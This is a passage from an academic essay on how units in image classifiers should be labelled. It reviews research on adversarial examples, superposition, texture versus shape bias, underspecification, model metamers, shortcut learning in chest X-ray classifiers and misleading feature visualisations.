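| Usual search, limit on each input value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's search, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual search, limit on total size | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
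| Nakkiran's search, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the attacked network almost every time, but a new network learns nothing from them about ordinary pictures. They act like a change to the extra input. The usual search finds at least some patterns that act like the weak values. The first row supports that reading less than the original experiment does, because the new network in that row followed the visible object more often than the perturbation.

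A network can also be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when the data contains no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made pictures that were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A rule that compares brightness would withstand a change of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Brightness is the only obvious pattern in these pictures, and the network failed because it had fitted its decision rule to the mislabelled ones.

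Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. The definition also allows mixtures of a robust feature with irrelevant values, which is a similar problem. Every robust feature has fragile counterparts that agree with it on all the data, such as the strong cue plus 100 times the extra input. The experiment with wrong labels can distinguish such a counterpart from a fragile pattern in the world, because a new network learns nothing from changes to the extra input.

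Engstrom and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that repairing the accidents won't be enough, because attackers can still exploit the useful features. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't fool other networks and can't be used to train them, as they would expect if fooling and training other networks both depend on shared features.

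For labelling units, this exchange matters more than who was right about adversarial examples in general. Nakkiran attacked one network in both ways, and each attack made it give the wrong answer almost every time. So a single "dog" unit could activate for one altered picture because it contains a pattern that goes with dogs, and for another because of a fault in the network. The label "weak shift" would fit the first picture but not the second. For the second, the relabeller would have to call the activation an error, as someone who had kept the label "dog" would have done from the start.

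### How crowded features could produce the same failures

The accidental faults Nakkiran describes differ from network to network. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, would produce faults more systematically. A layer represents a picture as a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. If the layer fits 100 features into 20 dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates its neighbours. If two directions have an overlap of 0.1, an activation of 1 in one feature adds 0.1 to the other.

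On ordinary pictures this rarely matters, because few features are active at once. Suppose that each neighbour of the "dog" feature overlaps with it by 0.1. If three neighbours are active at 0.3 each, they add 0.09 to the "dog" unit. The network can learn to ignore anything below 0.1, say, so the unit stays inactive. But if an attacker raises 50 neighbours by 0.05 each, every one adds only 0.005, and together they add 0.25, which is over the threshold. The unit is now active, though there is no dog and none of the 50 features has changed much.

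The attacker's gain depends on what limits the changes. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, pushing "dog" directly moves it by 0.05, while pushing all 51 features moves it by 0.30. If the limit applies to the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, the best combination moves "dog" only about 22% further than a direct push. Under this second limit, interference has a much larger effect with thousands of overlapping features than with 50.

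The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, with the overlaps as the weights, but the weights are there for a different reason. The averaging unit gives weight to each weak value because that value tends to occur with dogs. Here the 50 features might be wheels, bricks and other things unrelated to dogs, and they affect the unit only because the layer has too little room to store every feature separately. We could still use relational labels and say that the unit responds slightly to wheels and bricks, but those labels would describe how this network stores its features. A network that packed the same features differently would need different labels.

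Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then try to reproduce the original 100. These networks have no categories to learn. Researchers can measure exactly how many features a network stores per dimension, and can control this number because a network stores more features when each one is rarely active. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was active from always to 10% of the time. Vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one dip where the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

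They also tested whether robustness affects superposition. After adversarial training, the networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in a comparison of two networks, the average overlap in the robust one was about half that in the other. So in these toy networks, superposition and robustness each affect the other. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their superposition would suggest, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to how the features were arranged.

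For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder could rebuild its activations with a given number of entries. They take this as a sign of less superposition, though it is an indirect measure.

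They also counted the dictionary entries that were active for each picture. In the last stage of the network, the count rose from about 126 for ordinary pictures to 351 after a strong attack of many small steps, but only to 128 after a one-step attack. We would expect the rise to 351 whether the attack worked by nudging many unrelated features or by adding many faint patterns that do go with the wrong category, so the count doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

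Gorton and Lewis changed the real network's robustness and found a change in their measure of superposition, but they had no way to change superposition and see whether robustness followed. The claim that superposition causes adversarial examples in real classifiers depends on that second experiment, and they acknowledge that other causes may contribute. Superposition also isn't necessary for adversarial examples. The averaging unit reads 10,000 separate inputs without any superposition, yet a shift of 0.06 reverses it.

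Interference also doesn't easily explain why training on mislabelled pictures works. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it works because perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but none of their experiments tests this. If features overlapped purely by accident, learning to answer "dog" for faint wheels and bricks would not help a new network recognise ordinary dogs. The suggestion needs a further assumption, such as that networks tend to store features close to "dog" because they often appear together with dogs. But then the perturbation would be using a pattern in the photographs.

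### Seventy discarded features

Gorton and Lewis did not explain why training against attacks should reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that this training makes a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same number of dimensions. If so, the explanations given by Ilyas et al. and by Gorton and Lewis could both be right.

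Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and decided in advance which features were robust. Thirty had large amplitudes (values multiplied by 6) and seventy had small ones (values multiplied by 0.2). Elimadi then trained networks with each feature active 22%, 20%, 12% or 10% of the time. At every level, the adversarially trained network discarded exactly the 70 small-amplitude features. A network trained in the ordinary way discarded none when features were active 12% or 10% of the time.

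The match is exact, but the set-up makes it less surprising. When features are active 10% of the time, a typical input has about three active large features with values near 5.7, which gives it a total size of about 9. The attacker may change the input by a tenth of that, or roughly 0.9, while a small feature has a value of only about 0.19 when it is active. The attack is therefore about five times the size of the signal, and a network that reproduces such a feature will mostly reproduce the attacker's noise. Elimadi also chose the four levels from a range in which adversarial training was already known to discard more features than ordinary training.

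Elimadi also uses "non-robust" in a weaker sense than Ilyas and colleagues do. Their non-robust features predict a category, and an attacker can make them predict the wrong one. Elimadi's network has no categories, so its small features don't predict anything beyond themselves. Elimadi calls this an approximation and says the next step is to test real networks. Elimadi also reports that the discarded features interfered more with others than the retained ones did. That result is harder to judge because the formula for interference compares the 20 dimensions with one another instead of the 100 features, perhaps because of a notation error.

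The proposal makes the two accounts compatible. Photographs may contain many faint patterns that correlate with categories, and a network trained in the ordinary way may store as many as it can, which requires superposition. Adversarial training would then remove the faint patterns and so reduce superposition. But this would weaken the main evidence from ResNet18, because adversarial training would reduce superposition even if interference did not make the network easier to fool.

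They also still disagree about why the altered cat activates the "dog" unit. If the cause is a faint pattern that goes with dogs, we can relabel the unit, but if 50 unrelated features leaked into it, we have to describe the overlaps. Elimadi's experiment shows which features a network discards, but not which of these routes an attack takes through a network that keeps them.

### Artefacts

Buckner argues that some patterns are artefacts, which arise in a regular way when an instrument interacts with the world and are neither part of the world nor random noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This Doppler effect will mislead a listener who doesn't know about it, but anyone who understands it can use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed.

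Buckner's closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics. Any repeating signal can be approximated by a Fourier series, which is a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies. If the signal jumps suddenly from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level by about 9% of the jump before it settles. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The signal itself contains no overshoot, so anyone who takes the sum for the signal will get its value wrong near the jump. But the overshoot appears at every jump and reliably marks where the jump is, so it isn't noise.

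Suppose that the early layers of a network processed brightness in roughly this way, and that a later unit responded to the overshoot. The label "overshoot detector" would refer to something that exists only inside the network. "Detector of jumps in brightness" would refer to something in the picture and would usually be right, but it wouldn't explain why an attacker could activate the unit by imitating the overshoot without the jump. The function from pixels to activation includes the processing that creates the overshoot, so we could use it to predict the unit's response in both cases. To explain why the unit was useful in training, we would also need to know that jumps in brightness are common in photographs and often mark the edges of objects. Egan's approach of describing the mechanism and its surroundings separately therefore suits an artefact better than a single new label does.

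Artefacts are also a practical concern for scientists who use neural networks. Buckner mentions AlphaFold, a network that predicted shapes better than existing models for 40 of 43 test proteins. Such networks may rely on patterns spread along the whole protein that nobody can interpret. If these are artefacts, scientists need to know how they arise before they can use them safely. Researchers have explained one artefact, the checkerboard patterns that early image-generating networks left in their pictures. They traced these to an interaction between the network's design settings and the statistics of its data, and could then predict when the patterns would appear and reduce them.

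The experiment with wrong labels can't distinguish an artefact from a pattern in the photographs. Different cameras produce similar lens flare when the sun is near the edge of the frame, so a rule that treats flare as a sign of the sun would work on pictures from most cameras. Two networks trained in the same way could likewise share an artefact, and one could then learn a useful rule from the other's perturbations.

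A better test is to change how networks are trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports results from training methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing added noise. Non-robust features that were useful to networks trained on labels were of little use under these methods, whereas robust features remained useful. This is evidence that non-robust features are partly an artefact of training on labels. It isn't conclusive, because a network that fills in hidden parts of a picture has less reason to pick up faint patterns, even real ones.

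However, networks can learn to classify pictures from their high-frequency component alone, a result that Engstrom and colleagues welcome. This component is the finest detail in a picture and means little to people. A fixed mathematical filter extracts it, so it cannot be a product of any network's peculiarities. Photographs therefore contain faint information about categories, but this does not show that perturbations exploit it.

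### What would settle the matter

For a single altered picture, the most direct test would be to trace the activation of the "dog" unit back one layer. In the example with 50 features, the rise of 0.25 consists of 50 contributions of 0.005. A researcher could check whether each contributing feature is more common in ordinary pictures of dogs than in others. If most are, the perturbation relies on a pattern like the weak shift, and the unit can have a new relational label. If most have no connection with dogs, interference explains the activation. Sparse autoencoders can roughly list the features, but their reconstructions are imperfect, and an attack might work through the part they miss.

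Testing whether superposition is a general cause of adversarial examples would require changing the crowding in a real classifier and nothing else. Giving the same features more dimensions might reduce the crowding, but a larger network might also learn new features. If a classifier with no crowding kept the same non-robust features and remained as easy to fool, interference could not be the main cause. If it became much harder to fool while still using those features on ordinary pictures, the features would explain less of the vulnerability than Ilyas and colleagues supposed.

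Researchers could try to separate artefacts from patterns in the photographs by training networks with very different designs and training methods on the same mislabelled pictures. Any network able to detect a pattern in the photographs should be able to learn from it, while an artefact should help only networks that process pictures in a similar way. A failure to learn would be hard to interpret, since some networks may be unable to detect a real pattern. The strongest evidence would be a measurement of the pattern that uses no neural network, as the simulated pendulum allowed for SciNet. A researcher could then look for the pattern in new photographs of dogs and predict which ones should activate the unit.

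## Which description predicts what a classifier does on unfamiliar data

Researchers have often run trained classifiers on pictures unlike their training data. We can ask what someone could have predicted about the results from the distal label, a fine-grained label or the intrinsic function. Most of these studies record only the classifier's answers, so the unit here is the value behind one category's score, and its distal label is the category's name.

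### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture belong to different categories. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat, for example, the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, starting only from pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on the category they thought they saw.

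| Who answered | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The percentages count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50 gave the elephant-skinned cat a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. Someone who had relabelled the value behind that score as a detector of elephant skin would have expected a result like this, but someone who relied on the label "elephant" would not.

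The new label also fits results that were not used to choose it. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. The share of answers that followed shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81% with the same architecture. A network trained on ordinary photographs had a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on ordinary photographs but only 16.4% on repainted ones. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 79.0% on new repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The labels "texture" and "shape" account for this difference, because repainting removes the original texture, whereas ordinary photographs still have their shapes.

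### Texture or local shape

It is less clear that "texture" is the right word. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the transferred textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, and that they covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture's signal. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples of supposed textures that contain outlines.

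The usual score has problems of its own. It is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of pictures that a network classifies by shape and by texture. A network that names the shape in 6 pictures out of 100, the texture in 2 and something else in the other 92 has a shape bias of 75%, the same as a network that names the shape in 60 and the texture in 20. The pictures also affect the score. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by as much as training on repainted pictures had done. A large rise in the score can therefore come from the test pictures alone.

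Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. To remove texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces and mostly preserves edges. To disturb shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing, 83% after a 3 by 3 shuffle and only 28% after a 6 by 6 shuffle. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts.

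This comparison isn't quite even, because by the paper's own measures the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The 80% may therefore partly reflect the remaining texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and a finer grid creates more of them.

The labels "texture" and "local shape" may also overlap. The wrinkles in an elephant's skin are texture if we attend to how they repeat and local shape if we attend to their contours. An intrinsic description avoids this choice. The pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 by 3 grid and 37 in the 6 by 6 grid, so this ResNet-50 seems to need patterns more than 37 pixels wide but seldom needs any wider than 75. Both groups of researchers could accept that description, which mentions only pixels. But to predict how the network would classify an image of a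 cat with an elephant's skin, we would first have to find out how wide the patterns in elephant skin are.

Later networks often depend less on local shape. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%, compared with 76% for people. But some newer designs, including ConvMixer and versions of EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape. The networks closest to people had learned from pictures paired with text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise reports that standard image networks mostly follow texture on a small ImageNet variant with conflicting cues, while networks trained with guidance from language shift markedly towards shape. These studies compare training methods more directly than size, so they don't show that making a network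 larger is enough to make it follow shape.

The 2018 finding that ResNet-50 relies on texture may not hold for a ResNet-50 with modern training. The features a network relies on can also vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended most on colour, while networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did. The architecture alone would not have been enough to predict these differences.

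### Fifty networks with the same test score

Even a network's architecture and training pictures together don't determine how it behaves on unfamiliar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet with different random choices. They tested all the copies on deliberately corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

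| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation across copies | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

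D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. The two units that each average half of the weak values illustrate this. They are equally accurate about dogs in the first world, and each would get the label "dog". If the first 5,000 values lost their connection with dogs, the first unit would be right half the time and the second would still be right 98.3% of the time. Someone who had only the label and the ordinary test score could not have told them apart.

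But most of the loss in the table is common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, and the copies typically differed from that average by two or three points. Knowing only that ImageNet networks of this kind do badly on pixelated pictures would have been enough to be roughly right about all 50. Finding out which copy does best would require testing them on pixelated pictures, since their accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted it.

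The copies differed more on individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16.0% of ordinary photographs. On ObjectNet they differed on 50.9%, compared with 24.5% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable when accuracy is only 26%, because two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from one that the training data would cause in any accurate network. They cite a study in which a skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks carried information about the doctors' judgement that may not have been in the rest of the picture, so any network trained for the highest possible accuracy would have used them. A description of the data is enough to predict that defect. When the data leaves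 the choice between rules open, researchers have to examine the particular network. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of an eye-disease classifier and found two that had almost the same pattern of confidence on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different patterns on images from a fifth.

### Errors that carry over to other networks

Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for. An attacker without access to a network's weights can exploit this by training a substitute on similar pictures, making adversarial examples for the substitute and using them on the original network.

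Nakkiran made two kinds of perturbation. Both fooled the attacked network almost every time, but the kind that avoided patterns shared between networks hardly ever fooled a fresh one. An attacker who knew only the attacked network's function could not tell which kind would also fool other networks, because both work almost equally well on the attacked network.

An attacker who doesn't have a network's function can't compute how it will classify a picture, and has to rely on a fact about the training pictures instead. If a faint pattern goes with one category, for example, another network trained on those pictures will probably use it too. Ilyas and colleagues explain transferability in this way. A network that nobody has trained yet has no learned function, so any prediction about it has to come from the training data.

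The prediction does come from the substitute's function, as a defender of intrinsic descriptions could point out, but we expect the substitute to resemble the target because both learned from similar pictures, which is a relational fact. The prediction is also only a tendency, since under one of Nakkiran's two limits the usual search fooled the fresh network only about half the time.

### Noise that one network treats as a dog

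In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for inputs that are the same to a network but different to people, the reverse of adversarial examples. They call these inputs model metamers. To make one, they recorded the activations that a natural picture produced at some stage of a network, then changed random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. They kept the result only if its activations matched the original picture's far better than those of two random pictures match each other, and the network put it in the same category as the original.

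People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original picture. With metamers from the last stages of all ten standard image networks, people did little better than chance, and many of the metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels produced the same result, as did networks trained on the repainted pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, so a preference for texture does not explain it.

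Other networks also mostly failed to recognise these metamers. For example, image networks that had learned to recognise similar objects rarely recognised metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of image networks, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised well. Feather and colleagues infer that each network is insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks. Adversarial training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

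The units that average different halves of the weak values show how this can happen. Suppose we add 1 to each of the first 5,000 weak values of an ordinary input with a dog and subtract 1 from each of the last 5,000. The original averaging unit's activation doesn't change, so the altered input is a metamer for that unit. It isn't a metamer for the other two units. The unit that averages the first half now has an activation of about 1.03, and the unit that averages the second half has one of about −0.97, which means "no dog".

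Metamers are the strongest case for describing a unit by the function it computes. Neither "dog" nor "fur texture" gives any reason to expect a picture of noise to activate a unit as a photograph does. The two images share no visible property, only what this network computes from them. The table compares this result with the other two.

| Finding | What the networks share | How they differ | What someone would need to predict the difference or the shared error |
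|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Training pictures, procedure and ordinary test score | Accuracy on corrupted pictures and answers to individual pictures | The training data for the losses they share, and each network's function for the rest |
| Transferability | Wrong answers to altered pictures | Weights and sometimes architecture | The training data |
| Model metamers | The ability to classify ordinary pictures | The inputs that each one treats as equivalent | The function of the network in question |

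Networks share errors on adversarial examples that transfer between them, but they share almost nothing in how they respond to metamers. Much of this difference probably comes from how the images are made. An attacker makes a small change to a photograph, and the change often adds a pattern that helped classify the training pictures. The search for a metamer starts from noise and can end at any image whose activations match, including images far from any training picture, where training did little to make networks agree.

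### What a new hospital puts into the pixels

A camera is unlikely to produce a metamer by accident. To predict how well a classifier will do in ordinary use, we need to know which pictures it will receive, and chest X-rays show how much its performance depends on them.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, and used X-rays from Indiana as an outside test. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

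A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, so part of its success on the combined set came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would score 0.861 on the combined set. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but it could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image without them.

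Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall rate at 5%, and varied the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both hospitals | AUC on Indiana X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
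| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on X-rays from the two training hospitals when the hospital was a more useful clue to pneumonia, but it did worse on X-rays from Indiana than on those whenever the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed. When the rates were equal, it did about as well on both, so the label "pneumonia" was a reasonable guide to what it would do on unfamiliar X-rays.

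Several published COVID-19 classifiers were trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on similar data, with positive X-rays taken largely from scientific publications and negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

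To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the answers. The maps often highlighted the markers for left and right, which looked different in the two collections, so they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million and divided those for the positive one by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. The fine-grained label "marker from the positive collection" had led them to this experiment and correctly predicted the direction of the change, but they had to run the network to learn its size.

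Knowing exactly what function a classifier computes would not be enough to predict its results in a new hospital, as a made-up example shows. The classifier's pneumonia score is the sum of two values. The lung value averages 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The mark value is 2 if the X-ray has a certain scanner mark and 0 otherwise. The classifier reports pneumonia when the score is above 1.5. In the training hospitals, the mark is on 90% of X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others.

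| Hospital | AUC | Patients with pneumonia whom it reports | Other patients whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 0.94 | 87% | 13% |
| New hospital that never uses the mark | 0.76 | 31% | 7% |
| New hospital that puts the mark on every X-ray | 0.76 | 93% | 69% |
| New hospital with the mark on 10% of X-rays with pneumonia and 90% of the others | 0.34 | 37% | 63% |

The function is the same in every row. The accuracy of a classifier f in an environment E is the proportion of pictures x occurring in E for which f(x) equals the correct label y. Only f is intrinsic to the classifier. We can know f(x) for every possible x without knowing which x will occur in E, how often, or with which y.

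The argument that predictions off the training distribution should use the function instead of a label is right that the function holds for every input. Its main difficulty is that a prediction about a hospital concerns a population of inputs, which the function does not specify. This defeats the argument for using the function alone, but not Egan's own position, which includes facts about the environment.

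If X-rays from the new hospital are available, running the classifier on them works well and requires no description of it, intrinsic or relational. This gives the classifier's answers, but we also need the patients' diagnoses to find out how many are right. The choice of description matters most before anyone has the new X-rays.

At that stage, people know things like which scanners the hospital uses, which wards its patients come from and where its technicians place the markers. They can apply a fine-grained label to these facts directly, whereas to apply a function from pixels to activation they first have to work out how the facts affect the pixels. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that rely on the drains doctors insert to treat it, and reports that performance falls when X-rays with drains are left out. Zech and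 colleagues point out that such a classifier might miss patients in an emergency department, who have not had a drain inserted yet. Someone with the label "chest drain" can predict this without looking at any pixels.

Finding one shortcut does not guarantee good predictions of what a classifier will do on new data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also identify features such as a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If the disease is more common in men at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a classifier that uses sex will keep some of its accuracy, and a researcher may take this as evidence that it detects the disease. The label "COVID-19" would then predict the classifier's score correctly only because more men have the disease, and would fail in a hospital where men and women were equally affected.

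### The best description for each prediction

No single description wins on every kind of prediction.

| What someone wants to predict | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a particular picture, including an altered one | The intrinsic function | Running the network gives the answer exactly |
| Accuracy on new pictures from the training distribution | The distal label, with the ordinary test score | Fifty copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy |
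| Accuracy in a new place, before any pictures from it are available | A fine-grained label, with facts about the place | The facts concern things like drains and scanners |
| Which of several networks with equal test scores will do best in a new place | Each network's function, with pictures from the place | The label and the score are the same for all of them |
| Whether an error will carry over to a network that nobody has examined | A description of the training data | That network's function is unknown |

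The distal label accounts for the fewest rows in this table, but every row about accuracy depends on it to determine which answers are wrong.

It is still unclear whether a short intrinsic description, in terms of patterns of pixels, could predict a classifier's behavior as well as a fine-grained label. Running the full network will always predict its output on a given picture better than either, so a fair test would have to forbid it. Researchers could train several dozen classifiers with different seeds and give three groups of people different descriptions of each one. One group would get the category names, another fine-grained labels such as "chest drain", and the last short descriptions of pixel patterns. All three would receive the same facts about several new hospitals and would predict each classifier's AUC there and which classifiers would do best. They could then revise their predictions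 after seeing a few dozen X-rays from each hospital, without diagnoses.

If fine-grained labels predicted best before the X-rays arrived and pixel patterns predicted best afterwards, the right choice would depend on what people know about the new hospital. If pixel patterns predicted best at both stages, there would be much less reason to use labels that refer to things in the world, at least for prediction. The hospitals would need many more pneumonia cases than Indiana, which had only 39, so the 95% confidence interval around its AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. That is too wide to rank classifiers that differ by a few hundredths.

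## How labels on single units hold up when tested

Most of the distal labels in the last section were category names. Researchers label the units deeper in a network only after training. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that "dog" was the most frequent automatic label in a ResNet-50, covering more than 146 of 2,048 neurons. One likely reason is that ImageNet's categories include about a hundred breeds of dog. Even if all these labels are true, you can't tell from "dog" which of these neurons will be active for a close-up of a spaniel's ear, or what the network would get wrong without one of them.

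### A dog-head circuit, and cars in dog units

Olah and colleagues collected visualisations and photographs for their dog-head unit, and they also traced a circuit for dog heads, meaning a group of units and the weights that connect them. Two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step, activity in one pathway lowers activity in the other. Later units add the two together, so they are active for heads facing either way. A unit for a head with a neck has positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be.

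A unit labelled "dog head" may detect heads or only the parts that heads contain. A unit that adds up eyes, fur and snout wherever they appear in the picture could be enough for the network, and it would be active for most photographs of dogs. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something more elaborate. The weights are evidence for "dog head" that doesn't depend on any collection of photographs, but they aren't conclusive. Some more direct connections from the parts to the later units bypass the left and right pathways, so a jumble of parts might still activate the later units to some degree. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights.

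The same network also contains units that respond mainly to dogs but also to cars. One layer has a car unit, which detects wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car unit, and the network instead spreads the car signal over several of these dog units. Olah and colleagues think this saves units with little loss, because a later layer can still distinguish dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear together.

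A label is wrong if another short label fits the unit better over the same pictures, as when a whisker unit is labelled "cat". A unit has no single label if every short label covers only some of the cases in which it is active, as with a dog unit that is also active for cars. Suppose a unit is active for every photograph that shows a dog or a car and for no others, and that no photograph shows both. Among pet photographs where 20% show a dog and 1% show a car, "dog" is right for about 95% of the pictures that activate the unit. Among street scenes where 2% show a dog and 60% show a car, it is right for about 3%.

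"Detects dogs in photographs of pets" is true within its stated range, and may be enough for someone with an album of pets. "Dog or car" is true in both collections. Egan's complaint about disjunctive labels is weak here, because the list has only two items and the weights from the layer below show where the car signal comes from. But units with several meanings are harder to follow through the network. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

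### Visualisations that don't match behaviour

Olah used a feature visualisation to argue that unit 4b:409 detects heads and not just snouts. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether such a picture reliably shows how a unit responds to photographs. They first built networks in which it doesn't. In one, an added component distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that visualisation produces. A unit in the last layer still responds to feathers in photographs, but for artificial images it copies a unit for doughnuts, so its visualisation shows a doughnut. They altered the visualisation of every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualisation without changing its accuracy.

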